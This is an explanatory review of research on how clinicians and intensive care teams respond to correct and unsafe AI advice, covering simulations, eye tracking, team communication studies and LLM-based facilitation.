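| AI right in 70 of 100 disagreements | 14 correct suggestions rejected, 15 wrong ones accepted: **29 errors** | 35 correct suggestions rejected, 6 wrong ones accepted: **41 errors** |
| AI right in 30 of 100 disagreements | 6 correct suggestions rejected, 35 wrong ones accepted: **41 errors** | 15 correct suggestions rejected, 14 wrong ones accepted: **29 errors** |

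If a hospital warns its doctors about automation bias and they become more reluctant to accept AI suggestions, they will accept fewer wrong suggestions but also reject more correct ones. This is an improvement if the AI is usually wrong when it disagrees with them, but harmful if it is usually right. A study that tested only wrong suggestions would make the warning look successful in either case.

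The least experienced readers in the aneurysm study show the same trade-off in the other direction. They found 69% of the aneurysms without the AI's marks and all of them with the marks. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few scans this drop could be due to chance. They also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false alarms, compared with 9 when they judged the same spots without the AI. Telling these readers to be more sceptical might have spared patients some scans, at the risk of missing aneurysms again.

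Doctors can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. The most experienced readers in the aneurysm study could already do this, and their sensitivity and specificity both stayed high with the AI. Sánchez suggests that this is easier when the AI marks a spot that a doctor can check by looking. Checking a diagnosis written by an LLM takes much the same reasoning as making one independently. That would help explain why doctors have gained more from AI in detection tasks than in open-ended diagnosis, but no one has tested this explanation directly.

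The two errors also differ in their consequences. The radiologists in the aneurysm study overwhelmingly agreed that missing an aneurysm is worse than raising a false alarm, so some over-reliance on the AI's marks may be acceptable to them. Two of them also said that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up a flagged spot even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, so in a study of reliance they would appear to have believed the AI.

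## Do intensive care doctors notice unsafe AI advice at the bedside?

In most studies of wrong AI suggestions, clinicians assess an image or a written case on a screen. At the bedside they can also examine the patient, watch the monitor and ask the nurse, any of which might help them notice that the AI is wrong. Researchers at Imperial College London tested this in a high-fidelity simulation, a staged clinical scene with a mannequin and working monitors. The simulation let them give 38 intensive care doctors dangerous advice without endangering a patient.

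Two papers describe the experiment. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports what the doctors decided, and *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where they looked. The treatment advice specified how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give a patient with sepsis over the next hour.

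### One case from start to finish

The doctor enters the room and reads a handover note about a 33-year-old woman who came in short of breath the night before. She used to inject drugs. A heart ultrasound shows two badly leaking valves, possibly with clumps of infection on them, and her chest X-ray could show infection or fluid in the lungs. She is already on a small dose of noradrenaline, a vasopressor.

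The doctor then examines the mannequin, which breathes fast and has crackles in both lungs. The monitor shows a blood pressure of 103/38, and a paper chart gives the blood results. An experimenter plays the bedside nurse and answers questions with standard replies.

The doctor then chooses a dose of each drug, rates their confidence and says whether they would like a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they are senior themselves). The AI's recommendation appears only after these answers, on a large screen beside the bed, along with four explanations. The safe version recommends 30 ml of fluid an hour and 0.02 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram of body weight per minute, half her current dose. The unsafe version recommends 278 ml and 0.47 micrograms, nearly 12 times her current dose. At that dose her heart would have to pump against much more resistance, and the fluid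 in her lungs would get worse.

After saying how much they agree with the AI, the doctor confirms or changes the two doses and can again ask for help. The last question is whether they would stop the AI's recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The answer separates doses the doctor wouldn't have chosen from doses they think are dangerous.

Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with unsafe advice. The advice for the first patient was always safe, to build some trust. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. They told the doctors that the system had done well on past patients' records but that nobody had yet tested it on current patients, which may have made the doctors more careful.

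### How often doctors stopped the AI

| | After safe advice | After unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would stop the AI | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose, ml per hour | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose, micrograms per kg per minute | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The doctors could clearly tell dangerous advice from safe advice, but they would have let about 13 of the 76 dangerous recommendations go ahead. The abstract of Festor and colleagues' paper gives a more reassuring figure of 92%. It includes cases where the doctor would not have stopped the AI but wanted a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior would probably have rejected the advice.

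The 92% may overstate how often doctors noticed a problem. They wanted help in 40% of cases before seeing any AI advice, so a request for help doesn't show that they had noticed something wrong. The percentages imply that they asked for help in about 7 of the 13 cases where they let dangerous advice through (54%), close to the 57% for unsafe advice in general.

Doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. This would matter more in a hospital where dangerous advice was rarer than in the simulation, where it made up a third of recommendations. If a hospital's AI gave dangerous advice 5 times in 100 and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 4 of the 5 dangerous recommendations and 28 of the 95 safe ones, so seven out of eight interventions would block safe advice. Doctors might also become less watchful if dangerous advice were that rare.

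Doctors can be influenced by the AI's advice even when they would stop the AI. After seeing the advice, doctors changed at least one of their own doses in 105 of the 228 cases (46%). Festor and colleagues measured how far doctors moved toward the AI's dose, as a share of the gap between the two doses, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. For example, if a doctor plans to give 0.05 micrograms, sees a recommendation of 0.45 and moves a tenth of the way, the new dose is 0.09, nearly double the original, even if the doctor would have stopped the AI.

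For one patient, an 84-year-old woman with a urinary infection, the unsafe advice did noticeably shift the doctors' vasopressor doses. The shift wasn't apparent among doctors who didn't ask for a second opinion, so the advice apparently influenced mostly those who already wanted help.

It probably also helped that every doctor had examined the patient and committed to a dose before the AI's advice appeared. In the dog X-ray study, veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice rarely changed their minds. Doctors who saw the AI's dose on entering the room might have accepted dangerous advice more often, but the experiment didn't test that.

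### Seniority and the nurse

Doctors with less than five years in intensive care would have stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations, and more senior doctors 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The junior doctors asked for help much more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28% for the senior doctors. If requests for help count as catching the error, the junior doctors' rate is slightly higher, at 94% compared with 91%.

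A junior doctor's request for senior advice protects the patient only if a senior doctor is available to respond. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors should perhaps use some AI tools only when they can get this advice, which would be hardest to arrange on a night shift.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse challenged the doctor's final answer. If the doctor wanted to stop the AI, the nurse said it had learned from thousands more patients than the doctor had seen. The nurse then asked what the point of new technology was if they didn't use it, and what would happen if the family found out they had gone against it. If the doctor was willing to let the unsafe advice go ahead, the nurse argued against the AI.

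Thirty-six of the 38 doctors didn't change their answer. The other two, both juniors, had been about to stop dangerous advice but gave in and accepted it. No doctor who had missed the danger changed their answer after the nurse objected. With only 38 doctors, the true share who would change their minds could be from about 1% to 18%.

The nurse's arguments were about technology and blame, not the patient. A real nurse might say that the woman's oxygen level dropped the last time she was given fluid, which is evidence a doctor ought to act on. The experiment therefore measures resistance to social pressure better than it measures how doctors use a colleague's knowledge. Researchers in Zurich have studied that second question with whole teams.

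### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Only six of the 19 were senior. Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on something. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself.

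The doctors gave little of this extra attention to the explanations, which described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, its predicted effect on the risk of death, the measurements that mattered most, and the past patients who had most influenced the AI. On average, they fixated on each explanation 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. That difference was not significant, though the study was too small to rule out a real one. The doctors also did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin significantly more often after unsafe advice.

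Doctors may have noticed that something was wrong but not investigated. They may also have had little to investigate, since they had just examined the patient and could see that the dose was far too high. The explanations couldn't have helped much, because they were identical in the safe and unsafe versions of each case. The result is therefore weak evidence that explanations don't help in general, which other trials have tested more directly.

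The study is better evidence against judging explanations by asking doctors how useful they find them. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of the four types didn't match how much they had looked at each. The same group's earlier study with written cases, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), found that such ratings predicted doctors' behavior poorly.

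### When the advice is debatable

A working AI would seldom recommend 12 times the current dose. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studied advice that was open to dispute. The researchers asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four patients with sepsis, three of them with AI advice. The patients' data came from real hospital records, and the advice came from a retrained version of the AI Clinician, a well-known system that looks for the doses associated with better survival. The researchers picked moments when its recommendation differed from clinicians' most common choice.

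Seven of the 24 doctors ignored the advice throughout, usually because they were already sure what to do. Three followed it completely when they felt uncertain and overruled it when they didn't. Two accepted at least part of it every time.

The other twelve accepted the fluid but not the vasopressor, changed the amount, or postponed part of the plan. Sivaraman and colleagues call this negotiation, and most studies of reliance have no category for it. One of the twelve would start with fluids and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient hadn't responded. Another thought the AI's 75 ml of fluid over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her".

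Seniority didn't seem to explain whether clinicians accepted or ignored the AI's advice. Both clinicians who always accepted something were attending physicians, the most senior grade, and so were five of the seven who ignored everything.

Simple rates of agreement with the AI would have hidden most of the difference in clinicians' choices. Clinicians made the same choice as the AI in about 42% of cases when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they didn't. With the advice, they also matched the usual choice of senior doctors less often, in 50% of cases instead of 63%. Only six of the 36 assisted decisions that differed from that usual choice fully matched the AI. The advice may have pushed clinicians toward a third option, though with so few decisions the differences could be chance.

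We can't tell from this study whether negotiating led to better treatment, because nobody knew the best dose. A later experiment avoided this problem by having five specialists rate every possible treatment in advance. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave six complicated written cases to 228 US critical care physicians. The AI was real and often wrong on these cases. Physicians who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation chose a top-rated treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, but this difference wasn't significant.

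These physicians did much better than the AI even though they weren't good at spotting its mistakes. They chose exactly the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians who hadn't seen it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. They were helped by choosing neighboring plans, such as the AI's fluid dose with a different level of vasopressor. When the advice was poor, these plans were far more likely to be top-rated than plans further away. This benefit depends on the cases, because a compromise would have helped much less if the best treatment had been far from the AI's.

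### From doses to diagnoses

Doctors would probably catch a smaller share of wrong diagnoses than of unsafe doses, 83% of which they caught in the simulation. They can check a dose against the patient's current one and the range they normally use. A wrong diagnosis may look ordinary, like pneumonia in the 71-year-old woman with a clot in her lung. Nagendran and colleagues made the unsafe advice extreme to find the lowest rate at which doctors would follow something dangerous.

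A scan or a biopsy can often show whether a diagnosis was right, but the simulation had no agreed right dose. Even before seeing the AI's advice, the doctors disagreed widely, and their fluid doses for the same patient differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml an hour. A doctor who rejected safe advice may therefore have relied too little on the AI or may have had a better plan.

Doctors can partly accept an AI's diagnostic suggestions as well as its treatment advice, but in a different way. With treatment, a doctor can give half the recommended fluid. A suggested clot is either present or absent, but the doctor can add it to the differential diagnosis and order a CT scan without yet starting a blood thinner.

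Treatment advice can also change what a doctor thinks is wrong with the patient. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, had 25 doctors training in intensive care think aloud about complicated sepsis cases. One was surprised that the AI favored stopping both fluids and vasopressors, and reasoned that a sedative might be causing the low blood pressure. An intensive care clinician told the researchers, speaking generally, that "response to treatment is diagnostic information".

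Another doctor disagreed with advice to withhold vasopressors from a woman with liver failure. Explaining why led the doctor to the useful hypothesis that the patient had hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure caused by liver disease. But the doctor first said that the patient "may be in hepatorenal syndrome" and ended by justifying the treatment "because she has hepatorenal syndrome", with no new test in between.

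## How do intensive care teams use information from an AI?

Real intensive care involves more people than the Imperial College simulation, in which the doctor made every decision alone and an experimenter played the nurse from a script. Besides interviewing trainee doctors about sepsis, Sivaraman and colleagues followed six critical care teams on their morning rounds. A team usually had 4 to 10 people, including an attending physician, fellows and residents, a pharmacist, respiratory therapists and bedside nurses. It typically reviewed 5 to 10 patients in two hours, or one patient every 12 to 24 minutes. In that time, team members have to share what they know, and an AI's output helps only if someone mentions it.

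### What teams leave unsaid

A team knows more than any one of its members but often fails to use the extra knowledge. Christensen, Larson and colleagues (2000), in *Decision Making of Clinical Teams*, showed this with 24 teams, each made up of a resident, an intern and a medical student. Before meeting, each member watched a different version of an interview with an actor playing a patient. Some facts appeared in all three versions and others in only one. The teams mentioned the shared facts significantly more often than the others. They also gave wrong diagnoses significantly more often when the crucial fact appeared in only one version, an arrangement called a hidden profile.

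Even if nobody is shy or careless, the discussion will dwell on familiar facts, partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each of three doctors has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one of them knows comes up 40% of the time. A fact that all three know comes up 78% of the time, because the chance that all three leave it out is 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

Discussing facts the whole team already knows doesn't seem to help much. In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), teams of three physicians diagnosed more accurately when they brought up facts that only some of them had, but not when they brought up facts they all had. Team leaders asked more questions than the others and, over time, became more likely to repeat facts that only one person had at first.

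Differences in rank make the problem worse. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a systematic review of how nurses respond when hospital patients deteriorate, quotes a nurse who wanted "someone of seniority to back me up when the doctor scolds me" for calling the emergency team. Other nurses feared looking stupid or wondered whether they were overreacting. A nurse who knows the one fact that contradicts the diagnosis may therefore not mention it.

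### Who knows what

Suppose the 71-year-old woman with the undiagnosed clot is now on a ventilator in intensive care, still being treated for pneumonia. The night nurse noticed that her left calf was swollen. The pharmacist knows that she missed two days of the blood thinner meant to prevent clots. The ventilator's screen shows that she is breathing out less carbon dioxide than yesterday, although her breaths are just as large. This can happen when a clot cuts off the blood supply to part of a lung. Together these facts would make most doctors think of an embolism, but the attending physician hasn't heard any of them.

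Transactive memory is a team's shared knowledge of who or what knows which things. An attending who has it asks the pharmacist about blood thinners and the respiratory therapist about the ventilator, without having to remember the details. According to *From stable teamwork to dynamic teaming in the ambulatory care diagnostic process*, people are less likely to know who knows what when a team's membership keeps changing.

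Speaking up means voicing a doubt or contrary information to someone who can act on it. For example, when an attending orders a stronger antibiotic, a respiratory therapist might say, "I'm not sure this is pneumonia. Her carbon dioxide has dropped." A ventilator can sound an alarm, but a person has to recognize that the reading casts doubt on the diagnosis and say so.

Transactive memory can also mislead a team. Gurtner, Bizzari and colleagues (2009), in *Explicit Reasoning, Confirmation Bias, and Illusory Transactive Memory*, gave 20 groups of physicians a simulated emergency in which some symptoms pointed to the wrong diagnosis. Six groups reached the right diagnosis, eight reached it with help and six missed it. Physicians often read the patient's chart but failed to mention pivotal information. Their silence suggested to the others that the chart contained nothing important, an effect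 the researchers call illusory transactive memory. Some physicians heard a difference between the two lungs that would fit the wrong diagnosis, although the sounds were identical.

Groups that reasoned aloud and spoke to the whole room were more likely to get the diagnosis right. Failing to speak up could also be a problem when a team uses an AI. If a resident reads an LLM's list of diagnoses and says nothing, the rest of the team may assume that the list contained nothing unexpected.

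### The Zurich simulations

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, thought AI might help with both problems. An AI is likely to have information that nobody on the team has, and it isn't subject to the group's social pressures, so consulting it could lead to new diagnostic hypotheses. A nurse might also be less afraid of being blamed for contradicting a senior doctor if the contrary information comes from the AI. The researchers expected both effects to be more common in teams that performed well.

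Researchers observed 180 intensive care physicians and nurses during their yearly simulation training at a Swiss teaching hospital. They randomly assigned the participants to 45 teams of four, with everyone playing their real role. No team had worked together before. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin in one of three emergencies: a heart attack with a blocked electrical signal in the heart, multiple injuries with a collapsed lung, or septic shock.

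The AI was a ventilator that continuously adjusts its own settings to the patient. The researchers call it Autovent to keep the product anonymous. Everyone in the study had at least six months' experience with it, and the average was almost three years.

A coder who didn't know the hypotheses sorted what people did in the recordings into five kinds of act. A second coder checked a tenth of the material, and the two agreed well. The recordings yielded 9,850 coded acts, or about 220 per team.

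| Act | Example | Lower-performing teams, per 20 minutes | Higher-performing teams, per 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information from a colleague | Asking if the patient's pulse was already slow on arrival | 17.9 | 22.3 |
| Getting information from the AI | Searching the ventilator's screens for a pattern | 19.1 | 16.5 |
| Using other devices | Glancing at the heart monitor | 17.2 | 14.8 |
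| Developing a new hypothesis | Suggesting that air is trapped in the lungs | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Speaking up | Disputing a diagnosis because the patient's breaths are too small | 4.7 | 5.7 |

Two of the authors, both intensive care physicians who didn't know the hypotheses, scored each team's performance from the recordings and the mannequin's vital signs. Their checklist had 29 to 34 items, depending on the emergency, and covered the treatment as well as the speed and accuracy of the diagnosis. The 22 teams that scored above the median formed the higher-performing group, and the other 23 the lower-performing group.

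None of the five acts was significantly more common in one group than in the other. If anything, the higher-performing teams consulted the ventilator slightly less often. If they used it better, the difference must be in what they did after consulting it.

### What followed a look at the ventilator

To find out, Bienefeld and colleagues used lag sequential analysis, which tests whether act B comes directly after act A more often than chance would produce. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 acts, 200 are looks at the ventilator and 80 are instances of speaking up. Speaking up makes up 8% of all acts, so in a random order it would directly follow about 16 of the 200 looks. If it follows 26 of them, the excess of 10, divided by the standard deviation that chance would produce (about 3.4), gives a z-score of 2.9. Researchers usually treat a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 as statistically significant.

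The study's z-scores were as follows.

| Sequence | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the AI, then a new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Information from the AI, then speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Information from a colleague, then a new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Information from a colleague, then speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the higher-performing teams, members raised new hypotheses and spoke up after information from the AI more often than chance would predict. Regardless of group, team members did both less often than chance would predict after information from a colleague, although one of these results (−1.92) just misses significance.

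A z-score depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, so even 5.09 doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. The rates in the first table give a rough estimate of the effect's size, assuming each group produced about half the acts. Higher-performing teams voiced doubt after about 11% of their looks at the ventilator, compared with 8% expected by chance, or roughly one extra doubt every half hour. In lower-performing teams, both figures were about 7%. New hypotheses followed about 22% of looks in the higher-performing teams, compared with 19% expected by chance.

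### How different were the two groups?

The study doesn't clearly show a difference between the groups in new hypotheses. Bienefeld and colleagues report p = 0.012 for the lower-performing teams' z-score of 1.55, which would make that result significant too, but the correct p-value is about 0.12. Most of their other p-values match the height of the normal curve at the z-score instead of the area in its tails. The same mistake would give a p-value of 0.120 for a z-score of 1.55, so the reported 0.012 probably also has a misplaced digit.

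Correcting the p-value makes the result significant in only one group, but you have to compare the groups directly to show that they differ. If the groups produced similar numbers of acts and there is no real difference between them, the difference between their z-scores has a standard deviation of about 1.41 (the square root of 2). For new hypotheses, the observed difference is (3.01 − 1.55) / 1.41 = 1.0 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. For speaking up, it is (5.09 − 0.87) / 1.41 = 3.0, which is much harder to explain by chance.

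Even the 3.0 is probably too high. The analysis treats the acts as independent, but they come from only 45 teams. One outspoken nurse could supply most of a team's doubts, and one heated exchange could produce several in a row. If this clustering doubled the variance, the 3.0 would fall to 2.1. If it tripled the variance, the 3.0 would fall to 1.7, which is not significant. Calculating one figure for each team and then comparing the 22 teams with the 23 would have been safer.

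The emergencies may also have differed between the groups, since Bienefeld and colleagues don't mention taking a separate median for each emergency. A collapsed lung shows up on a ventilator much more directly than a heart attack does, so a team treating a collapsed lung has more reason to cite ventilator readings in an argument. If that emergency was also easier to score well on, the higher-performing group would contain more of those teams, and the pattern would partly reflect the patient's condition.

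### What the ventilator contributed

The ventilator adjusted breathing support automatically, but it didn't suggest diagnoses. Team members who consulted it were looking at measurements such as the size of each breath, many of which an ordinary ventilator also displays. The coder recorded looks at other devices separately, but the four hypotheses the researchers tested didn't cover what happened after those looks. The study therefore leaves unclear whether the AI made any difference or whether a good monitor would have worked just as well. It is useful evidence about how teams use data from a machine, but it can't show how they would respond to a suggested diagnosis.

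The definition of speaking up also makes a comparison with chance harder to interpret, because it ties speaking up to information from the AI or a colleague. The coder counted a contradiction as speaking up only if it came after someone had obtained such information, so a doubt that arose from the doctor's own examination might not count. However, this doesn't obviously explain why the two groups of teams differed.

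Bienefeld and colleagues describe talking to colleagues as having a suppressing effect on the team's thinking, but their analysis considers only the very next act. Questions tend to come in runs, so someone who asks whether the patient's pulse was slow on arrival may go on to ask about the blood pressure. Each follow-up question takes a place that a new hypothesis or doubt could have filled, and a hypothesis that comes three acts later doesn't count. These results are no reason to consult colleagues less, especially since Larson and colleagues found that teams diagnosed better when they pooled what only some members knew.

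It's also uncertain whether speaking up after consulting the ventilator improved performance. All 45 teams had the ventilator, so there was no comparison group without it, and the performance scores came from the same scenes as the coded acts. A team that understands the case may both raise better doubts and give better treatment, without the first causing the second. Better performance could also lead to more speaking up, because a team whose patient is stabilizing has more time to study the ventilator and argue about it. Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causes and that the teams could have diagnosed and treated the patient without the ventilator's information.

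They also worry that people may "hide behind the technology". If nurses get used to speaking up when a machine's data supports them, they may keep quiet about equally valid doubts of their own. Research on an older tool that doesn't use AI offers a hint of this. In *Critical Points of Risk*, Nadaf, Bench and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 nurses at a British hospital about the National Early Warning Score, which combines a patient's vital signs into a number. They found that junior nurses relied too heavily on the score and deferred to more experienced colleagues. A high score can support a nurse's concern, but a nurse who waits for one may say nothing about a patient who looks ill but has a low score.

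### Teams with a chatbot

No one seems to have published a replication of the Zurich study. For a later paper, *Human-AI teaming in critical care* (2024), Bienefeld, Keller and Grote asked clinicians and data scientists which tasks AI could or should take on, but didn't observe teams using it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an online experiment on AI support for emergencies such as major trauma. The doctors worked individually, and the paper leaves teams to future research. As recently as October 2026, in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich described the science of human-AI teams as "in its infancy".

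In the closest later experiment, Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi randomized eight teams of final-year medical students in Finland in early 2025 (*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*). Four teams had a laptop with ChatGPT-4o mini (a small free model), and the other four had no AI. Each team worked through 18 trauma scenarios that combined hands-on treatment with questions about diagnosis and management.

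The teams without ChatGPT got 93% of the scenarios right on average, and the teams with it got 83%. With so few teams, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). All four ChatGPT teams got the same three scenarios wrong. One of these asked when a patient with a chest drain needs open chest surgery, and every team without ChatGPT answered it correctly. Teams that copied ChatGPT's answers would be expected to make the same mistakes, but the researchers didn't keep the conversations, so they can't confirm that this happened.

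Facilitators noticed that the ChatGPT teams talked less. Students turned to the laptop or read ChatGPT's answers in silence, and they often deferred to the answers without discussing or checking them. The facilitators rated teamwork at 5 out of 5 for every team without ChatGPT, and at 3, 3, 4 and 5 for the teams with it. This difference was not significant either (p = 0.08), and the facilitators could see which teams had the laptop.

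The students wrote to ChatGPT in Finnish, had no training in using it and received several factually wrong answers. A better model would probably have made fewer mistakes, but it might not have got the teams to talk more. In Zurich, by contrast, consulting the machine tended to come before someone voiced a doubt, at least in the better teams. One possible explanation is that somebody has to interpret a ventilator reading, which can start a discussion, whereas a chatbot's answer can end one. Another is that the Zurich teams were professionals who knew their machine well. No study has compared the two kinds of AI in the same teams.

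*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that, across more than 2,000 written cases, combined answers from physicians and LLMs were more accurate than those of individual physicians, single LLMs, groups of physicians or groups of LLMs. But the researchers combined the answers themselves, so no physician had to persuade a colleague or admit a mistake, as may happen when a team at the bedside has to combine its views by talking.

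### AI that prompts people to share what they know

An LLM could also help a team without offering a diagnosis, by encouraging its members to share what they know. Two experiments have tested this with members of the public, who discussed hidden-profile problems in a text chat. The LLM did not have the participants' facts in either experiment.

In the larger study, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five chose a host city for a sporting event. In some groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds to draw out quiet members and keep track of the pros and cons. Those groups shared more information than groups without a facilitator, but neither they nor groups with a human facilitator chose the best city significantly more often.

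*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from 138 groups of three, each choosing the best of three job candidates. The system used GPT-5 and posted only when the model rated a message as likely to help. It could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for an alternative when the group was agreeing too quickly. With the system, 56.5% of groups chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The success rate was the same whether the LLM wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

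Better timing may explain the improvement, but the task was also easier in one respect. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had no wrong majority to overcome. In the city experiment, everyone's facts favored the same wrong city. An intensive care team whose members all suspect pneumonia is more like the groups in the city experiment.

Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the LLM were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore come from persuading the last member rather than from uncovering new facts. Groups whose members got private messages shared an average of 1.9 facts about the right candidate that only one member had known, hardly more than the 1.7 in groups without an LLM. If a facilitator mainly helps people agree, it could also help an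 intensive care team agree on a mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia.

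## How do a team's makeup and roles change the use of AI advice?

Few studies vary who is on the team. The Zurich teams always had four people, and in *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, which simulated a diabetic emergency in a child, an expert pediatric diabetologist led every team that used the GPT-4 chatbot. Researchers would have to give the same tool to teams with different members to find out whether an intensive care team uses AI better with a pharmacist, or with an experienced nurse instead of a new one. Most of what we know about roles comes from watching people do their usual jobs, or from asking them.

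Nurses may become less reluctant to challenge doctors as they gain seniority. In *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, one nurse said that new graduates "get fobbed off a little bit" when they call a doctor about a deteriorating patient, but a senior nurse described calling the emergency team even though a consultant objected.

Seniority also seems to affect how clinicians use AI. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), junior clinicians used a risk-prediction tool to structure their analysis, while senior clinicians spent extra time checking and criticizing the tool. A team might therefore scrutinize the AI more if a senior member consults it, but this is a guess based on how individuals behaved.

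Nurses can also disagree with an AI without telling anyone, by dismissing its alert. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital. The group most inclined to override alerts also felt least safe raising concerns with colleagues. This is weak evidence that nurses who are afraid to speak up dismiss alerts instead, because the study used that feeling of safety as one of six measures to sort the nurses into groups. The nurses also reported what they would do, not what they did.

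### A diagnostic screen in the operating room

Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025), in *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, filmed 14 teams of one anesthesiologist and one anesthetic nurse during a simulated appendix operation at a German hospital. Two minutes in, the mannequin's heart rate rose and its oxygen level fell. The cause was malignant hyperthermia, a rare inherited reaction to anesthetic gases that can become life-threatening within minutes. The early signs fit many other conditions. To treat it, the team has to stop the gas and give the drug dantrolene.

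Half the teams, chosen at random, had a touchscreen called Cassandra. When someone entered a suspected diagnosis, the screen showed it with six alternatives in order of probability. Each diagnosis had a row of boxes for its symptoms, colored green for present, gray for absent and blue for symptoms the team had to check. The prototype had no working AI, so a researcher in the next room updated the boxes by hand to match the mannequin. The teams may therefore have had better information than a real system would give them.

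The screen made the teams more alike. Without it, some teams talked a lot and others hardly at all, and many settled on a diagnosis without ordering a blood gas test, which would have made the diagnosis more reliable. All seven teams with the screen ordered the test, and most checked the symptoms in the order shown on the screen.

| | With the screen | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to final diagnosis | 545 seconds | 519 seconds |
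| Standard deviation of that time | 173 seconds | 284 seconds |
| Anesthesiologists' workload score | 9.86 | 11.45 |
| Nurses' workload score | 7.71 | 10.74 |

Only the difference in nurses' workload was statistically significant (p = 0.029). The screen didn't make diagnosis faster on average, but with so few teams, the true difference could be more than four minutes in either direction. Wolf and colleagues also say that the screen led to more reliable diagnoses. Every team eventually reached the right answer, because the scenario ended only when a team ordered dantrolene, so the claim is based on how thoroughly the teams checked.

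The lower workload fits what the nurses did in the recordings. In one team without the screen, the anesthesiologist phoned a senior physician and gave the diagnosis and the findings that supported it. The nurse could hear only one side of the call. In another recording, an anesthesiologist talked through the blood results, proposed a diagnosis and invited the nurse to respond, but the nurse never did. With the screen, one nurse typed in "Malignant Hyperthermia" and read the symptoms aloud while the anesthesiologist prepared an infusion. The two then went through the list together.

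Near the end of another session, the anesthesiologist was still considering sepsis, but the nurse wanted to act. The nurse counted the green boxes for malignant hyperthermia aloud and compared the total with those for the other diagnoses, and the anesthesiologist agreed to start treatment. Using the screen, the nurse could press the anesthesiologist for a decision without openly disagreeing. The nurse was right, but the number of green boxes is not a probability, because a fast pulse, which fits many conditions, counts as much as rigid muscles, which fit few.

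Teams without the screen often turned off the anesthetic gas as soon as they suspected malignant hyperthermia, whereas teams with it tended to do so later because they concentrated on getting the diagnosis right first. Switching to another anesthetic helps if the suspicion is correct and carries little risk if it isn't, so Wolf and colleagues suggest showing such steps next to the symptoms.

Teams with the screen also called the senior physician later, and more often to ask for extra staff than for an opinion. If a real system were wrong, the senior physician, who is best placed to notice, might arrive after the team had decided.

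Chance differences in the teams' makeup may explain some of these results. Six of the seven anesthesiologists without the screen were men, compared with three of the seven with it, while nearly all the nurses in both groups were women. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but some nurses may speak more freely to some doctors than to others. Seven teams per group are too few to average out such variation.

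### Combining answers without a conversation

The makeup of a group also matters when its members never talk. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues had a computer combine lists of diagnoses that physicians and five LLMs had produced separately for the same written cases. A diagnosis gets 1 point from each list that ranks it first, 1/2 point for second place, 1/3 for third, and so on. The computer also gives more weight to more accurate sources. Without those weights, the scores for the 71-year-old woman with the clot might look like this:

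| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 1 | – | 1/2 |
| Physician A | – | 1/2 | 1 |
| Physician B | – | 1 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 1/2 | **2** |

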